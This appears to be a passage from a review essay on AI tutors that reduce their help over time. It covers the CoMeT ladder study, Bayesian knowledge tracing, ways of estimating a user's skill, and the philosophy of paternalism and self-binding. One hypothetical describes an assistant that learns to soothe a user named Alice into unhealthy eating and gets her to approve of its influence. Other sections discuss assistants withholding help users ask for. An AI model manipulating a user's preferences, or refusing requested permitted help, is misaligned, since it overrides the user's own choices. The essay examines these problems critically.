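People rated the ladder as requiring as much thought about the approach as the tutor that only asked questions, and as less frustrating. They still found it more frustrating than simply getting answers. Its advantage over the questioning tutor is less clear than it appears from these ratings, because when people had to name the most frustrating of the three, 40 chose the ladder, 40 chose the questioning tutor, and 18 chose the tutor that gave answers.

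The 6.1% and the 59.5% in the last row measure different things. For the tutor that answered on request, Hou and colleagues counted every session in which it produced a complete program. For the other two, they counted only sessions that triggered a safety rule, which released help when someone said she was giving up or went through too many rounds. The ladder tutor wrote about as many complete programs in the chat as the one that answered on request, but these did not count as giving the answer away. The ladder tutor can be fairly compared with the questioning tutor, since the same safety rule applied to both, and that comparison shows that far fewer people reached the point of giving up when the help could increase.

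The ladder tutor differed from the answering tutor in what people had to do before they got their code. Sending 17 messages instead of 5 is a drawback, but for someone trying to become an analyst, deciding what the program should do may be the part most worth practising.

### When CoMeT was right to fade

Hou and colleagues examined 515 of the 551 cases in which the ladder tutor reduced its help, to find out what a learner has to show before a tutor can safely do so. The original rule relies on the learner answering the tutor's question correctly, but only 282 of the 515 reductions followed an answer of any kind. Often the learner had pasted in a corrected plan or program without replying.

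The researchers counted fading as having failed for a decision if the decision was still open at that moment and the tutor later had to make it for the learner. Fading failed no less often after a detailed explanation than after a brief reply. The tutor later had to make 30.3% of the open decisions after learners explained their thinking, 25.9% after they pasted in their work, and 20.4% after they merely said they were fine.

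What the learner wrote about mattered more than how much she wrote. When her message addressed the decision she was getting help with, or another one still open, the tutor later gave up on 28.8% of open decisions, compared with 40.3% when it didn't. When she wrote at length about some other decision, the figure was 65.0%. A tutor that takes long messages as a sign of progress, as CoMeT sometimes does, would be most wrong in these cases. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a message is about before considering how much it contains.

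That advice makes sense, though the 65% comes from only 20 decisions. The measure of failure is also indirect. It counts every decision that was open when the tutor stepped back, so if a learner settled the question about nine o'clock but got stuck on the discount, the first reduction in help could look like a mistake. And even if the tutor never had to make a decision for the learner, the learner might not be able to make it alone next time.

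### What people could do afterwards

The experiment took place in one sitting and included no test without a tutor, so it can't show which tutor left people more skilled. It also can't show which tutor helped more people succeed, because Hou and colleagues analysed only people who had passed all three tasks. People rated their understanding of their solutions slightly higher with the ladder than with the questioning tutor (3.66 against 3.40 out of 5). The ladder's lead over the answering tutor (3.47) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These ratings are a poor substitute for a test, since people can feel that they understand a program they could not have planned.

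The ladder also never withdraws help with noticing what needs to be decided, since even its lightest help names the decision that the learner has missed. In real tasks, an analyst has to notice for herself that "nine o'clock" is ambiguous. A learner who spots such things in her plan avoids the tutor's question, but one who doesn't can rely on the tutor to find them, in the third task as much as in the first. Hou and colleagues propose running CoMeT throughout a course, followed by a delayed test without the tutor and a task that requires applying the skill elsewhere.

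### Whether any tutor fades over weeks

Most language-model tutors don't fade even within a task. The tutors in Hou and colleagues' survey differ mainly in what they withhold. CodeHelp withholds the solution, CodeAid withholds code that would run, and Iris withholds both the code and the steps for writing it. Each gives beginners and advanced students the same level of help, which its designers chose. Another system releases the answer once a student shows that she understands, but doesn't increase its help when she fails or reduce it after she succeeds. The survey found one earlier language-model tutor that adjusts its help in both directions during a conversation, by scoring each contribution against a rubric.

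Older programs did more to adjust their help to the student's progress. QUADRATIC gave less help after a correct move and more when a student asked again, and Ecolab moved between five levels of help in the same way. Others bring back a worked step when their estimate of the student's mastery falls. These programs had an advantage over chatbots because their exercises were narrow enough for a correct move to be a reliable sign of success.

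None of the language-model tutors in the survey reduces its help from one week to the next. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) call the question of when to withdraw AI support "the 'fading' problem". They suggest that tutors with a lasting memory should remove prompts based on a student's speed and accuracy on past tasks, and should distinguish finishing a task from mastering it. They have not tested this design. Chung and colleagues' Taipei course lasted long enough to try it, but personalized only the problems.

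Even describing how human tutors reduce their support over weeks is difficult with the available data. In *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding*, Borchers, Zhang and Gurung (2026) analysed 1,576 online mathematics conversations between pupils and human tutors. Both referred to the wording of the problem more at the start, and pupils' messages came closer to the solution later on, though the effects were small. But the records had no student identifiers, so the researchers couldn't follow a pupil from one problem to the next to see whether the tutor helped less.

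A tutor that reduced its support over weeks would have to decide which rung to start each session on. CoMeT starts every task on the first rung, whether or not the learner has settled ten similar decisions before. This suits someone who has learned, but someone who is still struggling has to fail twice before she gets the kind of example that helped her last time. A tutor could avoid this by remembering that she usually needs the third rung. It would then have to keep testing whether she still does, or it would end up relying on an outdated assessment of her.

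## How a system could tell that a user has developed

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995, is the standard method for tracking what a learner can do in programs that set exercises with known answers. It allows for learning between exercises, but its estimates can be wrong when the learner gets help.

### Estimating a skill one answer at a time

Knowledge tracing assumes that a learner either has a skill or doesn't. The program can't observe which, so it keeps a probability of mastery, P(L), and revises it after every answer. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* lists the four numbers it needs for each skill:

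- P(L₀) is the probability that she has the skill before the first exercise.
- S is the probability of a slip, a wrong answer from someone who has the skill.
- G is the probability of a guess, a right answer from someone who doesn't.
- T is the learning rate, the probability that one exercise teaches her the skill if she lacked it.

After each answer the program applies Bayes's rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence:

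P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

It then allows for what she may have learned from the exercise itself:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + [1 − P(L | answer)] × T

Suppose the skill is calculating monthly averages, and the program starts with P(L) = 0.40, S = 0.10, G = 0.20 and T = 0.15. The learner solves an exercise alone. Someone with the skill would succeed 90% of the time and someone without it 20%, so the probability that she has the skill rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step raises it to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79, and a second unassisted success and learning step raise it to 0.95.

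The tutoring programs described in *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) keep setting exercises until the student reaches a mastery threshold of 0.95. *BEAGLE* (2026), a program that simulates learners, labels a skill as mastered at 0.7 or above, a threshold the student would pass after a single success.

### What help does to the estimate

Suppose instead that she solves both exercises with help, and that the help lets someone without the skill succeed 90% of the time. Success is then equally likely with and without the skill, so it is no evidence that she has it. The estimate still rises from 0.40 to 0.49, but only because the program assumes a 15% chance that she learned something. The estimate therefore depends on how the program treats help.

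| Treatment of help | After one assisted success | After two | After a long run of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.79 | 0.95 | Close to 1 |
| Allows for it (G = 0.90) | 0.49 | 0.57 | Close to 1, but slowly |
| Scores it as a wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.18 | About 0.17 |

A program that ignores help counts a skill as mastered after two assisted answers. A program that allows for help makes the same mistake after 16, because the assumed learning alone raises the estimate past 0.95, even though none of those answers supplied any evidence. Standard tracing uses one learning rate for every exercise, whether the answer is right or wrong. A designer who also uses the same rate with and without help is assuming that people learn as much from assisted work as from unassisted work, which the chatbot experiments called into question.

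A program can still learn something from work done with light help. A success multiplies the odds that she has the skill by (1 − S)/G, which is 4.5 when she works alone, 1.8 with a hint that lets half of all beginners succeed, and 1 with the strong help above.

Many programs take the third approach. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, they count only the first attempt at each item and usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing whether language models can trace knowledge, likewise scores a correct answer as 0 if the student had already revealed the solution. This prevents false mastery but can make a program underestimate a student's skill. The Python learner's tutoring program opens every exercise with hints. If it counted them as requests for help, its estimate would stay near 0.17 however skilled she became.

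Three unassisted successes in a row would undo that error, raising the estimate from 0.17 to 0.56, 0.87 and then 0.97. The pooled success rate in the earlier example needed more than a hundred exercises to catch up. A program that allows for learning needs very few unassisted answers, but someone has to let her try exercises without help.

### How well the estimates predict a test

Corbett and Anderson tested the method on 25 students who were learning to program in LISP. Each student did 38 required problems and then extra ones, 29 on average, until the tutor's estimate for every skill reached 0.95. On tests without the tutor, 56% of them scored at least 90%, compared with 24% of a group that did only the required problems. The model had predicted an average score of about 90%, but the students averaged 83%. It also distinguished strong students from weak ones poorly on the first two tests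 (correlations of 0.24 and 0.36), though better on the third (0.66).

Corbett and colleagues review two follow-up studies that looked for the cause of the overestimate. Forgetting didn't explain it, and neither did low motivation, because the students who scored below the model's predictions spent longer on the test than the others. The most likely explanation is that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as choosing whichever command the on-screen skill display had not yet ticked off. The less a student knew about the underlying facts, the more the model overestimated her (correlation −0.63).

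More exercises of the same kind would not have helped these students much. When the tutor gave extra feedback on the facts, students needed about as many problems to reach the threshold (39, compared with 40 without it) but averaged 96% on the test instead of 86%.

Repetition within one sitting can mislead in a similar way. A later algebra tutor often had students do the same calculation twice in one problem. Students made fewer errors the second time, presumably because they could copy what they had just done, but made more again at the start of the next problem. If the Python learner plots three files in ten minutes, the second and third plots are weaker evidence than the first.

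### The logic-puzzle experiment

These students had a tutor that mostly checked their steps. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can also ask for part of the answer. The 124 participants in the analysis, all American residents with degrees, solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. In two conditions they could click for "AI help", a simulated assistant that revealed the correct position of one object, and in the third they had no help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one help condition and 0.18 in the other.

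The randomly assigned conditions had mostly weak effects. People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, and those with expensive help asked 3.3 times. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in requests, or the one in improvement between cheap help and no help, in up to one experiment in ten.

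Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups. The clearest difference was in time per puzzle. People who had had cheap help took 112 seconds, those who had had none took 92, and those who had had expensive help took 87, so access to help didn't simply make people slower. A tracer that recorded only right and wrong answers would not have detected the difference in time.

The finding about overprediction is a correlation, because participants chose whether to ask for help. Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final performance from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects a minute for people who had used help and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. Because one formula covered everybody, overestimating one group meant underestimating the other. The meaningful result is therefore the gap of 0.37 between the groups, about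 a tenth of the average final performance. That gap is modest, but the help was also limited. Each click revealed one position out of six and carried a penalty for the user, whereas a chatbot can write the whole script without one.

Wu and colleagues also looked for behaviour associated with improvement. After they allowed for initial ability, the number of requests had no association with it, but the share of time people worked before first asking for help did. Each extra minute of working alone, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. This association is fragile. It was no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers accounted for the three conditions, and people who wait before asking may be keener to learn. Still, it suggests that an assistant would do better to record when a user asks for help than how often.

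### The stock–formation gap in usage data

The same problem affects the companies that run assistants, which have records of millions of people. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls it the stock–formation gap. Usage data show "stock", the skill people already have, far better than "formation", the acquisition of new skill. The distinction applies to a person in a particular field, so an experienced programmer counts as forming skill while she learns an unfamiliar library.

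Fan uses Y for the immediate output, such as a finished script, and K₀ and K₁ for what a person can do unassisted before and after a period of use. The quantity of interest is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Conversation records contain many examples of Y but no measurement of K₀ or K₁. For example, Anthropic's Economic Index draws on more than four million conversations, none of which shows whether the user could have done the task alone afterwards.

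Y and K can move in opposite directions. Fan cites a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. Their unsupervised scores rose, but their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell. Other things also changed in those years, so the study can't establish that ChatGPT caused the decline. Fan claims only that current data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills in the population.

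Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without help, some of them after a delay and with unfamiliar problems. An assistant could do the same for one person. The Python learner's assistant has six months of finished scripts, and even a few measurements, with dates, of what she can do alone would make that record much easier to interpret.

### Five signals compared

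A system could look for such evidence in several places, each with its own cost and its own way of going wrong.

| Signal | Cost to the user | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| An occasional task without help | Time, and perhaps a worse result | She slips, doesn't try, or uses another tool |
| A quick diagnostic question | A few seconds and an interruption | It tests a fragment of the skill, and she may guess |
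| What she asks for, and how | No effort, but some privacy | Borrowed jargon looks like knowledge |
| Edits to the system's output | No effort, but some privacy | An unedited script may be one she checked or one she never read |
| What she reports about herself | One question | She misjudges herself, or the answer goes out of date |

A task done without help gives the most direct evidence of what the user can do alone. In the tracing example, one unassisted success moves the estimate by 0.39, and one heavily assisted success moves it by 0.09. When Liu and colleagues took an assistant away without warning, people skipped more problems, so a surprise test partly measures willingness to try. An assistant would get better evidence by announcing the task in advance and scheduling it when the user has nothing due.

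A system could instead ask quick diagnostic questions. Kalyuga reviews two kinds that he developed, partly with John Sweller. In the first, the learner sees a problem briefly and gives only her first step. Asked to solve 5(x + 2) = 30, a beginner might write 5x + 10 = 30, someone more practised x + 2 = 6, and someone fluent x = 4. Skipping steps shows that a learner has stored the procedure as a unit. Scores on such questions correlated with scores on conventional tests at up to 0.92, and the questions took as little as a fifth of the time.

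In the second kind, the learner sees a possible step and says whether it is correct. These scores correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with what researchers found by observing students solve problems in mechanics and mathematics, and testing was more than three times as fast. The format suits tasks with several good solutions, but it makes guessing easy. If a person without the skill is right half the time, the tracing example needs five successes to reach 0.95 instead of two.

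Students also learned more when programs used quick tests to set the level of help. In one algebra study, students whose help followed their results gained 0.46 standard deviations more than those whose help did not, and in another the advantage was 0.55. Some students in the comparison groups worked through the stages that the program had chosen for a partner, which makes it more likely that the benefit came from matching the help to the person rather than from better exercises. This is the best evidence for any of the five signals, though it comes from high-school algebra and mechanics and from the researchers who designed the tests.

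### Estimating skill from conversation

An assistant already has its users' messages, so the easiest method would be to infer skill from them, but a single request is not enough. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) asked models to place a user on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Methods that didn't question the user were right 16% to 22% of the time, no better than guessing. This was almost inevitable, because the same question could come from a user at any level. That is realistic, since anyone can paste in a sentence full of technical terms.

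Asking worked much better. Cao and Huang's system asked the user an average of 1.2 questions about what she knew and how she reasoned. It then identified human participants' levels correctly in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the topic. Participants also rated these conversations more highly than those with a system that didn't ask, so a short question need not annoy users. However, each participant was acting out an assigned level, using a list of what someone at that level would know, and real users are unlikely to show their level so clearly.

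Long records may help less than one would expect. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 a company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and had them estimate how well employees knew particular subjects. The estimates differed from 27 people's self-ratings by an average of 21 points out of 100 for the best model and 33 for the worst. If the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale, answering "50" every time would be off by 25 points on average. Errors were large when records were very short, but with longer records, adding messages did not steadily reduce them.

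One reason may be that the method assumed users don't change. The messages covered more than seven years, and the method averaged its estimates across channels, ignoring when people had learned things. Someone who asked basic questions in 2018 and answered other people's in 2024 would get a score between those two skill levels. Watanabe and Ishimaru acknowledge that their flat list of skills ignores how knowledge develops. Newer models may well do better, but no model can recover knowledge that people never put into a message.

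Two more studies suggest that signs of skill are scattered and short-lived. *RecQuest* (2025) tested methods for estimating how much people knew about a subject from their conversations with a recommender, and the most accurate was right 52.4% of the time. Single messages rarely contained explicit cues, which instead built up over several turns. *ExPerT* (2026), which used both wording and typing behaviour, found that some people changed their rating of their own expertise within a single session, raising it as a topic became familiar and lowering it when they met something unexpected.

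Self-report is therefore a weak signal and a weak standard for checking the other signals. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues excluded eight of their 150 recruits because their reports of using AI disagreed with the log, even though the question covered only the past hour. People may still be useful judges of effort. Kalyuga describes programs that combined quick-test scores with the learner's rating of how hard the task felt, on the reasoning that a fluent person succeeds with little effort. These programs taught more than programs that didn't adapt, but in a direct comparison they did no better than programs that adapted to test results alone.

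There is even less evidence on edits. Fan includes checking and correcting among the parts of a task that either the person or the assistant can do, and a user who fixes a real fault in a script has shown that she can recognize it. But none of these studies tested whether edits predict unassisted performance. The number of edits also depends on what the system offers. Qin and colleagues' participants, for example, edited personalized suggestions far less than general ones. Counting edits would give a user credit for renaming variables, so a system would have to check whether each change corrected something.

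Messages and edits are probably most useful for deciding when to run a better test. If the Python learner starts naming the functions she wants and catches a wrong column by herself, the assistant has reason to offer her the next plot to write alone, but not yet to stop helping. Hou and colleagues' results with CoMeT are consistent with this, since the length of a learner's message was a poor guide, worse than its subject.

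### Forgetting, and practice beyond mastery

A system that notices progress also has to notice decline. In standard knowledge tracing, mastery is permanent. The estimate can fall after a wrong answer, but only because the program now doubts that she ever had the skill. A common extension, which *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) uses throughout, adds a probability F that a learner loses a skill she had:

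new P(L) = P(L | answer) × (1 − F) + [1 − P(L | answer)] × T

With F = 0.05, the new estimate can never exceed 0.95, however many exercises the Python learner solves, so a program that kept the old threshold would never let her finish. This simple formula also applies forgetting once per exercise rather than once per day. If she merged files confidently in June, then left the task to the assistant and did no exercises until December, her estimate would not change. A program for long-term use needs to account for the time between exercises.

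Giving more weight to recent answers is a simpler way to allow for change in either direction. *Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance* (2015) reports that this significantly improved predictions on both real and artificial data. But Koren found that discounting older film ratings made predictions worse. The difference makes sense if skills change quickly and in one direction during a course while many tastes last for years. Discounting all the evidence in a user model at the same rate would then be wrong for either skills or tastes.

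Newer models use more information. *Frac-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (2026) includes the number of hints and attempts a learner used on the previous exercise, and the ratio of all her past hints to all her past attempts. The data file called this ratio a "gaming index", but the researchers renamed it because it does not show that a learner is cheating the tutor. They also note that their mastery estimate is defined by the model and is not a test score.

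*FoundationalASSIST* gives a language model the student's whole history in order, including times and any revealed answers, and asks it to predict her next answer. The researchers left mastery out of the evaluation because, in their view, language models can handle surface facts, such as whether an answer was right, but not hidden quantities. More detail about the help she received should improve predictions of her next answer in the same program. A test outside the program is needed to find out whether it also improves predictions of what she can do there.

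Practice can still be useful after a learner reaches a high probability of mastery. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues assume in their theory of skill that knowledge keeps gaining strength after a person has acquired it, so further practice makes her faster and less prone to error. An estimate of 0.95 can hardly reflect this improvement because it has almost no room left to rise, but response times can. A tracer that counts right answers doesn't distinguish a learner who plots a file correctly in ten minutes from one who does it in thirty seconds, though only the second is likely to manage it while thinking about something harder. A system that hands a skill back to the assistant as soon as the learner reaches the threshold could therefore keep her from developing that fluency.

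### From school exercises to open-ended work

Weighing a success by how likely it was without the skill makes sense for any kind of work, but that likelihood is much harder to estimate outside a course. Tutoring programs take their slip, guess and learning rates from many students who did the same exercises. Nobody else has worked on the Python learner's sales files, so an assistant would have to guess how likely a beginner is to clean one correctly.

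The system would also have to decide what counts as one skill, which is difficult even in a narrow school subject. In the algebra tutor, errors in writing a formula fell over the first three problems and then jumped on the fourth. The designers had treated writing a formula as one skill, but the fourth problem's formula had an extra term, and writing formulas with that term turned out to be a separate skill. They could see this because 34 students had seen the problems in the same order. One person's varied requests to an assistant would not show such a pattern.

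The assistant can still check some of her work. It can see whether a script runs and compare the script's totals with those from a version it has written privately. But planning an analysis or writing up the results has no correct answer to check against. Kalyuga suggests that asking whether a proposed step is sound could work for loosely defined tasks, but the studies he reviews used sentences, motion problems and graphs. Language models could also mark open questions, and Fan cites research in which tests marked this way reached conventional standards of reliability with as few as 14 questions. Fourteen questions is reasonable for a course but far too many for someone with a chart due at four.

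For open-ended work, then, an assistant may do better to store narrow facts than a general skill level. Unlike "new to Python", an entry such as "plotted a file without help on 12 June" shows a later reader how old it is, how narrow the task was and how much help the user had.

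## Who should decide that help is withdrawn

Suppose the Python learner's assistant has good evidence that she can now plot a file alone. It could stop plotting files for her, offer to let her try, or carry on as before. The case for withdrawing the help has four premises:

1. She would benefit from having the skill.
2. She wants the skill, or would endorse having it.
3. The system can judge when she is ready.
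4. She will learn if the help goes away.

Even if all four are true, they show only that she would be better off with less help. They don't entitle a company to make that choice for her, just as knowing the right treatment doesn't entitle a doctor to skip the patient's consent.

The benefit is uncertain, because if an assistant can always write a better script than she can, writing plotting code herself may be about as useful to her as doing long division. The best reason to withdraw help anyway is that she still has to notice when a script is wrong, and in Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who used AI fell furthest behind at finding bugs. But noticing errors depends more on reading code than on writing it from memory, so this is a reason to withdraw only some kinds of help.

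What a user "would endorse" is an unreliable standard, because an influence strong enough to change her can also make her approve of the change. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he endorses having become one. A designer can guard against this by relying on what the user said before the system could influence her. The Python learner's wish to become an analyst qualifies because she stated it before then. If she had never mentioned it, the designer would have to guess what she would endorse.

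The system may also misjudge whether she is ready, and research on expertise reversal suggests that mistakes in either direction are harmful. But its judgement doesn't need to be as accurate if she makes the final decision, because declining a mistaken offer to let her try takes a few seconds, far less than the afternoon she could lose if the system wrongly refused to help.

Finally, she may not learn even if the help is withdrawn, because she can get it from another chatbot. Students in the fading experiments worked inside one program for the length of a lesson. Outside a lesson, the effect of withdrawing help depends on what people do next.

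### How people respond to withheld help

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, studied one weekly lab in a large programming course. A chatbot explained concepts but would not write code unless students pressed a "See Solution" button, which was available once they had started a chat. The instructors had told students they were welcome to use the button. Of 885 students, 440 pressed it on at least one of the three tasks, and 122 pressed it on all three.

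The design of the lab probably raised these numbers. The instructions for the first task told students to ask the chatbot to write the function, a request it was set up to refuse. The chatbot also didn't receive the text of the problem, but the solution feature did. Some students may therefore have used the solution feature because the chatbot was badly informed, not because it held back help. Many students seem to have decided case by case whether to press the button. About 39% pressed it on the first task and 38% on the third, but only 17% on the second, where they had to fix a small error in a loop.

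Most students who left the guardrails on said they wanted to learn by solving the problem themselves. A few thought looking at the solution was cheating, although the course allowed it. Those who switched the guardrails off were stuck, wanted to check their work, had a deadline or were curious. Some blamed a lack of self-control, and one wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Starting late doesn't explain much of the behaviour. The button was used by 35% of students who started on the first day and about half of those who started on any later day.

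Students who used the button on all three tasks averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for everyone else. That gap alone doesn't justify an instructor locking the button for weaker students. They may have pressed it because the hints weren't enough for them, and Kapoor and colleagues did not test what anyone learned from the solutions.

Other studies found stronger resistance. Hou and colleagues review cases in which students used unrestricted chatbots against course rules. In another case they review, pupils given an agent that only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to do even that. In a third, students rated a tutor that taught by questioning as less helpful than direct help, and they learned no more from it. Human supervision doesn't remove the problem. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, one tutor described overriding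 the AI because frustrated pupils "lost complete interest in the question."

Some people, however, don't want the answer straight away. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut. Students use AI so differently that any single policy on withholding answers will frustrate many of them.

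### Alice's two requests

Some of Kapoor and colleagues' students might have wanted the button on Monday and wished on Friday that it had never existed. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this kind of conflict with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food.

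An assistant that follows Alice's initial preferences refuses to place the order, and one that follows her current preferences places it. An assistant that aims for her final satisfaction may do something worse than either. Carroll and colleagues imagine one that learns in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging a better diet. It supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up contented and approves of its influence, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

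Under the cautious ParetoUD objective, the assistant could not order the burger if Alice's earlier self would rate that as worse than having no assistant. The assistant could still suggest a dinner that both versions of Alice like, but if there were no such dinner, it would have nothing to offer.

The difficulty arises partly because Carroll and colleagues' reward functions rate what happens to Alice but can't directly rate changes in her preferences. Her first request was about such a change, since she wanted to become someone who eats differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model should include such wishes. They also point out that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to obey.

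The assistant has to work out whether Alice has changed her mind or is having a weak moment, and she might use the same words in both cases. One solution is for Alice to agree, when she sets the rule, that any decision to lift it takes effect the next day. Her later self would then have the final say, but not while she is hungry. The assistant's refusal in the meantime would do her little harm, because she can call the restaurant herself.

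### Paul, Pettigrew and Callard on changing selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul's examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. Every vampire may recommend the change, but a human can't simply rely on their advice, because becoming vampires changed their standards too. Paul concludes that people facing such a choice can only decide whether they want to find out who they would become, because they can't reliably imagine how much they will like the result.

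This undermines "she will thank us later" as a reason for withdrawing help, since a user who became dependent might also be thankful. But it doesn't justify keeping her as she is, and Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul in arguing against anchoring people to their current values. Learning to plot a file is also much easier to imagine beforehand than parenthood. The Python learner can try it for an afternoon, although she may not be able to judge in advance how a career as an analyst would change her.

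Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves and pick the option with the highest weighted total. The ratings from the coaching example illustrate this if we leave past selves aside. If the assistant does the work, the learner remains a novice, and both her present and later selves rate the choice 5. If it coaches her, her present self rates the choice 1 and her later, skilled self rates it 8. With weight w on the later self and 1 − w on the present self, coaching scores (1 − w) × 1 + w × 8, or 1 + 7w. Doing the work for her scores 5 at any weight, so coaching scores higher when w is above 4/7, about 57%.

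The same weight would also justify making the independent user dependent, since her ratings follow the same numbers. Pettigrew's method therefore needs a separate reason to give less weight to some future selves than to others. It also inherits the problem of comparing ratings from different selves.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) helps tell the two users apart. Callard studies people who are working to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, such as someone who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening, so she acts on a provisional reason, which Callard calls proleptic, and expects to understand it better as she learns. On this view, the Python learner's hope of becoming an analyst already counts as a reason to learn, even on days when she would rather have the script, whereas the independent user doesn't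 hope to become dependent.

The three philosophers disagree most about a learner who has never said she wants to code. Pettigrew's method could still favour coaching her if her future self would value the skill enough. In earlier work, Pettigrew argued that people can estimate their future values from the reports of others who have been through a similar change, and a company with millions of user records could make such estimates. Paul would object that she can't learn from other people's reports whether she wants to become like them. On Callard's account, she has no aspiration for the assistant to support, and it can't give her one, because she has to do the aspiring herself.

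I find Callard's account the most useful because it gives a reason to take a user's stated goal seriously without letting the system invent a goal for them. Its weakness is that people sometimes say they want to learn things when they don't mean it.

### Self-binding and paternalism

People can settle in advance which of their selves should decide. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without being lured to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The case is fairly easy to judge because the danger ends once the ship has passed, whereas Alice's request has no end date.

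Derek Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman plans to give away the land he will inherit. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he changes his mind and asks. His wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that his older self can't release her from it. An assistant that reasoned this way could hold Alice for life to what she said in one conversation.

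Self-binding can work, but people don't always do it well. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch had people proofread texts under different deadlines. Those who set their own deadlines did better than those with a single deadline at the end, but worse than those who had to meet evenly spaced ones. This suggests that an assistant should propose a schedule for reducing help and let the user accept or change it. People can also be pleased with the limits they set themselves, as was the programmer in Yang's reports who had ruled out complete code.

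If the user hasn't agreed in advance, withdrawing help for her own good is paternalism. John Stuart Mill accepted a limited form of it in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a bystander may pull back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the risk and still wants to cross, the choice is his. By this standard, an assistant may ask whether the user wants a hint or the whole script, but it shouldn't keep withholding the script once she has said she wants it.

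Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism doesn't require force, so a company that withdraws help may be paternalistic even if users can write the script themselves or go elsewhere. If I refuse to help a friend build shelves because I think he relies on help too much, I am replacing his judgement with mine on a matter that is his to decide. Refusing because I am busy would be different. A company can sell a tutor that gives only hints, because its customers will know what they are getting. It is harder to defend selling a general assistant and then deciding that some customers have had enough help.

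### Three users

A learner asks on Monday to be taught how to plot sales data. On Thursday, she asks for the finished chart, which is due in an hour. She would benefit from the skill, but she is unlikely to learn much in that time, and missing the deadline could have serious consequences for her. The assistant should make the chart and offer to go through it with her on Friday. Monday's request didn't cover deadlines, and holding her to it now could be relational schema lock-in.

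But if she has an urgent chart every Thursday, she may never learn. The assistant could point this out once and ask whether she wants a rule for next time. In coursework, by contrast, the teacher may reasonably decide what help students can use, because the teacher sets the assignment to make them practise.

The argument for withdrawing help fails for a shop owner who wants a sales chart every month and has no interest in learning Python. She might be glad afterwards if an assistant made her learn, but that wouldn't give the assistant the right to make her.

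The answer can change when other people depend on a professional's skill. If doctors get worse at spotting growths without AI, patients are at risk whenever the AI is unavailable. A hospital that requires its doctors to practise without AI is protecting patients, so the objection to paternalism doesn't apply. But the hospital or a regulator should make that decision, not the software company.

A blind analyst needs the assistant to describe every chart she makes, and practice will not change that. A rule that reduces help after each success would take the descriptions away because they help her succeed. The user model therefore has to distinguish between help that gives her access to the task and help that replaces a skill she could learn. She may want permanent descriptions of her charts but hints on her code that fade.

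The independent living movement, in which disabled people campaign for control over their own support, defines independence as deciding what help to have, not doing without it. An assistant could follow this principle by letting any user mark a kind of help as permanent without giving a reason. Disabled users could then stop the assistant from testing whether they still need that help, without having to disclose their disability.

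### The learning modes companies offer

The large AI companies mostly let users decide whether help is withdrawn. ChatGPT's study mode asks questions, explains ideas step by step and checks understanding, though it sometimes gives a direct answer. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, users can turn it on or off. Administrators of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces can require it for ordinary conversations. Parents can also schedule "Study hours", when new chats on a linked teenager's account start in study mode.

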